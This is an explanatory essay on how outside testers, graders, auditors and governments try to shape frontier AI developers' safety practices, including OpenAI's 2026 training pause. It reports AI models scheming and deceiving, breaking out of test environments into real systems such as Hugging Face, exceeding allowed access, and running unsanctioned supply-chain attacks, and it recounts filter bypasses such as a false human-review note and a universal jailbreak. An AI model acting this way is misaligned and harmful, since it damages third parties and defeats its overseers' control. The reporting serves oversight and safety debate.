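Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue their own goals (called scheming), has had access to early versions of several models. In 2025 Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI prototypes of its filters before they went live, along with models that had varying amounts of protection. It also gave the testers the filters' scores during their attacks.

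These arrangements have led to specific repairs. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government testers had got past an early filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request. It said it had fixed the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, which works for many different harmful requests, by disguising the whole conversation. Anthropic then redesigned the filter system. OpenAI said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. Together, the flaws let an attacker take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, though it had already released the product.

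Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 is a clearer case of a company fixing a problem before release. Apollo found that an early version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the model, even internally. Anthropic attributed much of this behavior to the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions, and reported that it had largely fixed the problem before the release in May 2025. Anthropic's own staff had also noticed this readiness, so Apollo may deserve only part of the credit.

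It is easier to credit outsiders with a repair of this kind than with a new policy. If a tester reports a vulnerability and the company fixes it the next day, the only plausible alternative is that the company's own staff were about to find it. But most of these accounts come from the developers, who have little reason to list the reports they ignored. Many vulnerabilities also remain after these repairs. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. However, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

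In a 2026 test, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings on 4 August and no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

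Anthropic announced changes to its training and security on 31 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. UK AISI doesn't deserve all the credit for these changes, because five days before its report, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions during other tests.

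Anthropic found a fourth break-in because it was preparing to show its records to METR. The company's own search of about 141,000 transcripts had left out the set that contained it. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, then searched a broader sample of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

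### What testers give up for access

Companies that consent to outside testing set the conditions, including how long testers get. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Apollo had an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for a short time before the model's release in February 2026. The model's output so often included remarks that it was probably being tested that Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

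In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies it worked with could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could start one that would be hard to shut down. METR was unusually frank about the terms of its work. The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could redact or anonymize information about themselves. METR also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, partly because its work relies on good relations with the companies.

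Redactions can be harmless. When OpenAI had parts of METR's GPT-5 evaluation removed, METR's Lucas Sato described the missing passages in general terms, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of them affected the conclusions. Readers had to take his word for this, but they knew what kind of material was missing.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed public record of cooperative scrutiny concerns Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR began reviewing them in 2025. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions.

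Two months later METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

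In its next report, a 186-page document published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In October, METR published a review of the report's section on this risk (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

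The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that the company left out of its public report. Their agreement about the level of risk is also less reassuring than it sounds. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, that reassurance no longer applies once the company trains a more capable one.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, although METR made minor changes after the company commented. Anthropic was already changing these terms. On 15 October it announced that it had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR staff moved into its offices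 with company equipment, and Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions. It kept the power to require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Anthropic used that power heavily on the first results, which METR published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a sensible reason, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at one company could help its rivals do the same. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, and can check little more than before.

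METR still disagreed with Anthropic after gaining the new access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The disagreement matters because a safety framework works only if the company notices when it has reached a threshold.

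Other developers have not gone as far. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

Critics doubt that any of this can restrain a developer. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR says it shares a research centre with some AI companies' employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit. Before the new arrangement, METR wrote that it did not intend to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

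Gyges is right that METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, but that matters less if the aim is to find and report faults. A tester can do that without authority, as the fourth break-in shows. Authority matters when the company disagrees with a finding, as it may over the early warning threshold, or when the remedy is expensive.

### Grading the companies against each other

While METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies that gave it inside access, graders compare companies on purpose and mostly have to work without such access.

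The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, testing and use. The average score was 37 for ten developers in October 2023 and 58 for fourteen in May 2024. It then fell to about 40 for thirteen in December 2025.

For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to report on themselves. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. These disclosures are good evidence that the index changed what companies published, because the companies made them in response to it. The disclosures don't show that any company handled its data or tested its models better than the year before, and in many cases companies were only describing what they already did.

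The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. The researchers had changed the questions, and some companies graded for the first time, including xAI, did badly. IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so the average describes few of the companies. The researchers still concluded that transparency had got worse. If so, two years of public grading had not been enough to preserve the earlier gains.

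The AI Safety Index tries to grade companies' conduct as well as their openness. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The industry's weakest category was existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people.

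The grades have not risen much. Anthropic got a C in the first edition in December 2024 and a C+ in every edition since, while OpenAI slipped from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026. A better rank also doesn't always mean better conduct. Meta rose from sixth to fourth partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In the same edition, the reviewers criticized Meta and the three companies above it for weakening or dropping pause commitments.

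The reviewers worked mainly from public material and the institute's survey of the companies. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the survey, including all three that failed. Those three may well be the least careful, but a company that does good work and says nothing about it would also get a low grade. A developer can therefore easily improve its score by answering the questions.

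Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that let customers download their models. It told Axios that its customers can build in whatever safety controls their situation requires, and that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. The objection has some merit, because a bank that runs a model on its own computers may not need the protections of a public chatbot. But customers can also remove safety controls. And a company that releases its models openly can still test for dangerous capabilities or publish a safety framework, which Mistral had not done when METR compiled its list.

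Another objection is that the panel leans toward one view of AI risk. The reviewers include Stuart Russell and David Krueger, both known for warning about catastrophic risks from AI, and the institute campaigns on the subject. A strict panel will give low marks, so Anthropic's C+ depends as much on the reviewers' standards as on the company. Strictness affects the companies' ranking less, since the panel applies the same standard to all of them, but the ranking still depends on which subjects the panel chose to grade. Reviewers who cared most about privacy or concentration of power might have ranked Mistral much higher.

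Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the index was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He gave no example but noted that more than half of them now answer the survey, which drew hardly any interest at first. The companies evidently notice the grades, but no public evidence yet connects a grade to a delayed model or a better safeguard.

### From invited tests to audits

Grades would be more reliable if someone independent had checked the facts behind them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a system in which outside auditors with access to confidential material would verify developers' claims and judge their practices against agreed standards. An audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Full reports would go to the board and in some cases to regulators,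 and the public would see a summary or a redacted version.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest roughly matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommended that the leading developers move soon to the second level, where auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels do not exist yet.

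Much of the plan is about keeping auditors independent. Companies would have to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that they can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait a set period before hiring an auditor's staff. A separate body, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Governments could require audits before buying AI systems, and Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028.

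Anthropic's arrangement with METR meets part of this standard. METR has deep access, and Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should neither hold equity in a company they evaluate nor depend on it for money. METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, it accepts free access to models from several developers, and Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement.

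More fundamentally, auditors need a standard to audit against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on them. Alignment researchers also seldom check each other's work. A small pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent check of its central claim.

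Cotra proposes that companies publish more of their evidence, so that many researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. Anthropic's redactions in November did the opposite. An auditor can already confirm whether a company ran the tests it promised or fixed a reported vulnerability. But it is still a matter of opinion whether those tests would catch a dangerous model, and most of the evidence that could settle the question is confidential.

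## The case for government direction

When Anthropic removed most of METR's most informative evidence from a published assessment in November 2026, METR could do little except say so. A government can make a developer hand over such evidence, and can act on it even if the developer disagrees. The case for giving governments this power has three premises. The harm from a bad release falls largely on people outside the company. A developer that slows down alone to prevent that harm loses ground to its competitors. Only a state can impose rules on every competitor and check what they all do.

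### Who bears the harm

A developer keeps the income from a model but pays for only part of the damage it causes. In November 2026 a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Investigators had not finished their work, but if Burnham is right, the department was harmed by a misuse that the tools' developers might have made harder.

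Courts can make a developer pay damages, which gives it some reason to be careful. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that holding a company liable after a catastrophe does not undo the harm. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

Some critics think the danger is exaggerated. After the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" in a post quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic's best evidence against this view is that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes an essay by Amodei. Defenders can use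 the same hacking ability to repair their systems, so it's unclear from this finding how much harm will follow. The case is more speculative for biological weapons and models that escape control, which Amodei himself describes as risks that may come soon.

### Why a developer may not slow down alone

Suppose Halden and Corvid, the two invented developers, each have a new model ready. Each can test it fully for two months or rush it out now. The table gives illustrative profits in millions of dollars, with Halden's first.

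| | Corvid tests | Corvid rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Halden tests** | 100, 100 | 60, 120 |
| **Halden rushes** | 120, 60 | 90, 90 |

Halden earns more by rushing, whatever Corvid does. It would earn 120 instead of 100 if Corvid tests, and 90 instead of 60 if Corvid rushes. Corvid faces the same choice, so both rush and earn 90 each, although each would have earned 100 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the damage a rushed model does to outsiders, because neither company pays for it.

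A fine on rushing can change the outcome. If it is certain and exceeds $30 million, testing is the better choice whatever the competitor does. A fine of $25 million works only if the companies trust each other: Halden prefers to test if it expects Corvid to test (100 against 95), but to rush if it expects Corvid to rush (65 against 60). Regulators will also miss some cases. If q is the chance that they catch and fine a company, and g is the most it can gain by rushing, the fine F has to satisfy

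qF > g

With a one-in-four chance of a fine, F must exceed $120 million.

Under a licensing system, a company can't sell an untested model, so it earns nothing by rushing, and nobody needs to estimate the gain from doing so. However, a slow or mistaken licensing office can cost a company all its income from a safe model.

The companies could instead agree that both must test. Each would gain $10 million compared with a race, but either could gain a further $20 million by skipping the tests while the other ran them. They would need someone to check that both complied and a penalty of more than $20 million for cheating. An agreement between rivals to delay their products might also count as collusion under competition law. OpenAI has asked policymakers for legal certainty that developers may work together on safety, which Khan reads as a request for protection from antitrust law.

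This argument's weakness is that it depends on the assumed payoffs. Halden would test without any law if customers would pay it over $30 million extra for a tested model. Some customers moved to Anthropic in early 2026 because of its restrictions on military use, but customers can rarely judge how well a company has tested for biological or cyber risks. The table also assumes that both companies do better when both test than when both rush. If each could earn $110 million when both rushed, they would oppose the rule, even though the public would need it just as much.

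### From a request to a recall

The table ranks seven ways governments can direct developers, based on how severe the consequences of refusing are. Most of the penalties come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bipartisan bill that critics compared with Anthropic's draft.

| Form of direction | What officials do | What a company loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ask for early access to a model | Goodwill, but no legal penalty |
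| Published guidance | Describe good practice | Nothing at once, though courts or customers may later hold the lapse against it |
| Procurement terms | Buy only models that meet set conditions | Government contracts |
| Disclosure law | Require safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day under the bill |
| Mandatory testing | Require an outside assessment | The same fine as for breaking the disclosure rules |
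| Licence | Forbid release without approval | All sales of the model |
| Order to withdraw | Stop the use of a model, even after release | Income from the model; for defying the order, up to $10 million per violation per day under the bill, and up to ten years in prison for wilful breach |

One example of a request is an executive order of June 2026, which asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Mandatory testing ranks above disclosure, although the bill's maximum fine is the same for both, because outside assessors can find things that a company would leave out of its own reports. The ranking varies by company. One that sells heavily to the government may fear losing contracts more than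 a fine for poor disclosure. A licence may also restrain developers more than a power to withdraw models, because the company must first show that its model is safe, whereas officials must show that a model is dangerous before they can order its withdrawal, and customers keep using it until then.

The bill's fines may be too small to deter the largest developers. Its strictest tier covers companies with revenue above $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. Even for a company that only just qualifies, a fine of $1 million a day is less than a quarter of revenue. A long lead over competitors could easily be worth more than that fine. A court could also order the company to comply, which may matter more than the fine. A company of this size would hardly notice the penalty for failing to register, which is $10,000 a day.

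### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In 2023 and 2024 Amodei thought that detailed safety laws would probably miss the worst risks, and Anthropic later backed laws that required only disclosure. By June 2026 he had changed his mind. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve, and calls for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

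The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay was more tentative about blocking models and gave lawmakers a range of options. Under the strongest, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Under the weakest, which Anthropic chose for the draft bill that leaked in October, the agency could act only through the courts. The leaked draft is hard to reconcile with the company's position in June that Congress should not override state laws without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

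OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published a week before Amodei's essay, called for a permanent federal framework with a stronger CAISI at its centre. In the full text, which Khan reproduces, the company argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development. Once CAISI had the staff, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. But CAISI's job would be to test and recommend, "not to approve or block deployments". If it missed its evaluation deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

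Khan's main criticism is that such a rule constrains companies least when CAISI is busiest. She suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission. In the payoff table, Halden gains $20 million or $30 million by rushing, so OpenAI's plan would change its choice only if bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits cost it more than that. But OpenAI also proposed that federal agencies stop using frontier models that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation, which would add a real cost for companies with government customers.

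### Whether officials know enough

A state can verify what developers do only if its officials understand what they are looking at. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. He adds that Anthropic has had the same trouble with its own rules, and that a fixed list of requirements could easily lead the company to spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on items that turned out to matter very little. Anthropic can rewrite its list faster than a legislature can amend a law. Progress on the FRONTIER Act has been slow too. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August 2026 that one congressman was pushing for a committee session on the bill in September and, after an incident involving OpenAI, wanted to add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported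 that by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

Supporters reply that governments can buy expertise. An earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. Khan notes that there are about five frontier developers, few enough for the government to test their models itself. The Federation of American Scientists worries that the June order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. The federation recommends outside checks by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money.

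More money alone would not give governments the methods that private auditors also lack, such as an accepted way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. The objection therefore applies most to laws that prescribe particular tests or safeguards, and least to laws that make companies disclose evidence and admit outside examiners, which can work while experts still disagree about what the evidence means.

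### Rules that suit the largest companies

A rule that binds everyone may still burden a small company more than a large one. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers. The proposals address this with size thresholds. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say it focuses on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The act's heaviest requirement, a continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier, applies only to developers that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years.

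Thresholds protect most small companies, but they don't stop large ones from shaping the standards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Lawmakers may have sensibly chosen rules they knew companies could follow, but the pattern would also fit an industry veto. CAISI would face a similar problem under OpenAI's plan, because it would develop its measurements with the developers and rely on data they supplied. Khan's remedy is to publish the methods, have independent experts check them and leave the final decision to CAISI.

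### Power over models as political power

Officials who can block a dangerous model can also use that authority to punish a company they dislike. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accused Anthropic of inviting far-reaching controls, but he still called the June order against its models "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". Governments can also use their purchasing power for aims other than safety. A presidential memorandum in June directed national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable or materially change an AI system they relied on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement might stop a developer from withdrawing a faulty model from military users.

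The best reply is that governments already have much of this power, and a statute could limit it. The June order used existing export controls. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to give written reasons for a final emergency order. The order would last 90 days unless renewed, and the company could challenge it in court. Emergency orders under the Act would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

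These limits have gaps. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and courts could review it only on constitutional grounds unless a final order followed. An official might avoid the limits altogether by giving another reason for a restriction, such as trade policy. Such a law would make political misuse harder to hide but could not prevent it entirely.

### Rules that stop at the border

Even a well-designed national law binds only the companies within its jurisdiction. If one country makes testing compulsory, developers may train and release models elsewhere, or foreign competitors may take the lead. The payoff table also applies to countries, but there is no higher government to impose the fine.

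Burnham's proposal is meant to deal with this. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that AI had reached a tipping point and could start to do serious harm, according to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that UK AISI had warned him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

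He wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency in 2027. Its core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. Under its four guardrails, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts could check how developers managed those risks, and the public could be confident that AI was used for good and kept from bad actors.

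Amodei proposes a more forceful answer to the border problem, a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and coordinate their safety rules. Losing access to chips would penalize countries that stayed outside. But it could also make rivals more determined to build their own chips and less willing to accept inspections.

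Britain has less leverage over other governments and AI companies. Burnham has offered other countries UK AISI's expertise and asked developers to be transparent, but his announcement included no penalty for those that refuse. The compact is only a request for now, so it belongs at the bottom of the ranking.

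## The case that companies mostly follow their own interests

Many of the concessions that outsiders have won from developers cost little money. OpenAI lost no sales when it dropped its exit agreements, and Google gave up only a small contract when it left Project Maven. Sceptics conclude that a developer changes its safety practices when an accident, a customer, an investor or a rival makes the change good for business. On this view, campaigners, researchers and officials often get credit for a decision that the company had already made or was about to make.

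In terms of Baron and Diermeier's model, the sceptical claim is that meeting a demand is usually at least as profitable as carrying on as before, so the company would have changed even if campaigners had offered no reward and threatened no harm. An accident or near miss can make a change profitable without any campaign. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million and would prevent a $500 million accident. If managers put the chance of the accident at 1 per cent, the expected saving is $5 million, so they leave the safeguard out. If a near miss then leads them to raise their estimate to 10 per cent, the expected saving rises to $50 million, and they install the safeguard whether or not anyone is protesting.

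The claim that companies mostly follow their own interests can be tested only if those interests don't include avoiding outside pressure. Boycotts and fines cost money, so if avoiding them counted as self-interest, every concession would be self-interested and no evidence could count against the claim.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The sceptics' best evidence comes from OpenAI in 2026. In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, several OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The tests ran with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

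Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI already had a tool that could have caught this. The company monitored many of its training runs by checking the notes that models write as they reason, but it did not monitor these tests. It later estimated that its improved system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the forbidden behaviour in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related fault in early July did not recognise its significance. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI extended its monitoring only after the break-in, much as the sceptics would predict.

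### Astra and the August halt

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Critical is the top level in the company's Preparedness Framework for safety. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company had come to its conclusion about Astra the night before. OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

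On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider halt. It had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. Other research and work on customer products continued.

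Reports of "the pause" often describe several halts as one. The table separates them, using OpenAI's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and its update two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Work that OpenAI stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Straight after the July incident | Resumed case by case under tighter controls |
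| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After the incident, for two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August | Much of it still paused on 18 August |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Large run restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | No date given | Still on hold on 1 September |

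On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, the first model it had put at that level, but judged its safeguards strong enough for release. The model came out two days later. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own leading models the same week, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but put no figure on either. The new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the break-in investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI could easily afford that. If the 50 million subscribers it reported early in the year each paid $20 a month, they brought in $15 million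 about every 11 hours. The delays probably cost more, but outsiders can't estimate them without knowing when OpenAI had planned to release Astra.

### Accident or framework?

The order of events suggests that OpenAI was responding mainly to the accident. The earliest halts came immediately after the break-in, more than two weeks before the company decided that Astra might be Critical. They also covered models that OpenAI had not rated Critical, so the framework's rule for Critical models did not require them. The company was also protecting its own property, since the models had got into its research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

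OpenAI has been inconsistent about whether it added new safeguards because of the Hugging Face incident. It told reporters on 18 August that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to harden its infrastructure.

But the accident doesn't easily explain the restrictions on Astra, which OpenAI imposed within a day of its finding. The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in force since April 2025 required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, "irrespective of deployment plans". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI's steps matched the framework's rules. A company thinking only of sales has less reason to restrict a model it isn't selling yet.

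Outside pressure in 2023 may have helped shape those rules, and so helped to slow a model in 2026. OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023, a month after Britain's AI safety summit, for which the government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. But the evidence for a link is only circumstantial, since OpenAI describes the framework as its own guide to spotting new capabilities and planning for them.

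The framework still left the important judgements to OpenAI. Its staff ran the tests, and an internal group recommended safeguards. Management could accept or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework during the halt. A framework like this can help cautious managers win an internal argument, but it can't do much to restrain managers who want to go ahead.

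Anthropic is a rough comparison. Its models had also broken into outside systems during tests, and it faced the same reporters and lawmakers, but it had softened its pause commitment in February. On 14 August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). As of mid-August, OpenAI, which had made the stronger commitment, had paused, and Anthropic had not.

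This favours the framework as an explanation only slightly, because the accidents also differed. OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment, while someone had given Anthropic's models internet access by mistake. By 2 September Anthropic had also paused some training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). So Anthropic took a similar step despite its weaker promise, possibly in response to its own accidents, OpenAI's example or its critics.

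### Reporters, lawmakers and staff

Outside pressure probably affected what OpenAI disclosed more than what it paused. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the break-in. The next day, as AI executives demanded details, the company said it would publish a technical report after completing its review, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face had released its own account by 29 July, so OpenAI could no longer keep the details to itself. OpenAI published the full report on 26 August, alongside a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI's report included the warning it had missed in May, which a company worried only about lawsuits would have preferred to leave out.

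OpenAI also had reason to expect government action. Officials had limited its GPT-5.6 model in June. On 4 August UK AISI disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Members of Congress were also pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A company in that position might slow down to make a law look unnecessary. OpenAI didn't give this reason in its August statements, but a company with that motive probably wouldn't disclose it.

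The company may have worried more about losing its own researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of them would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Sceptics can call this self-interest, because researchers are hard to replace. But researchers would leave over safety only because they care about it, and campaigners try to encourage that concern.

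### What UK AISI found in Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The testers used simulated systems, so the model could do no real damage, and switched off the filters that would normally block hacking. Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Astra attempted this in 29.2 per cent of the simulations, creating fake identities and slipping malicious code into invented open-source projects (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026).

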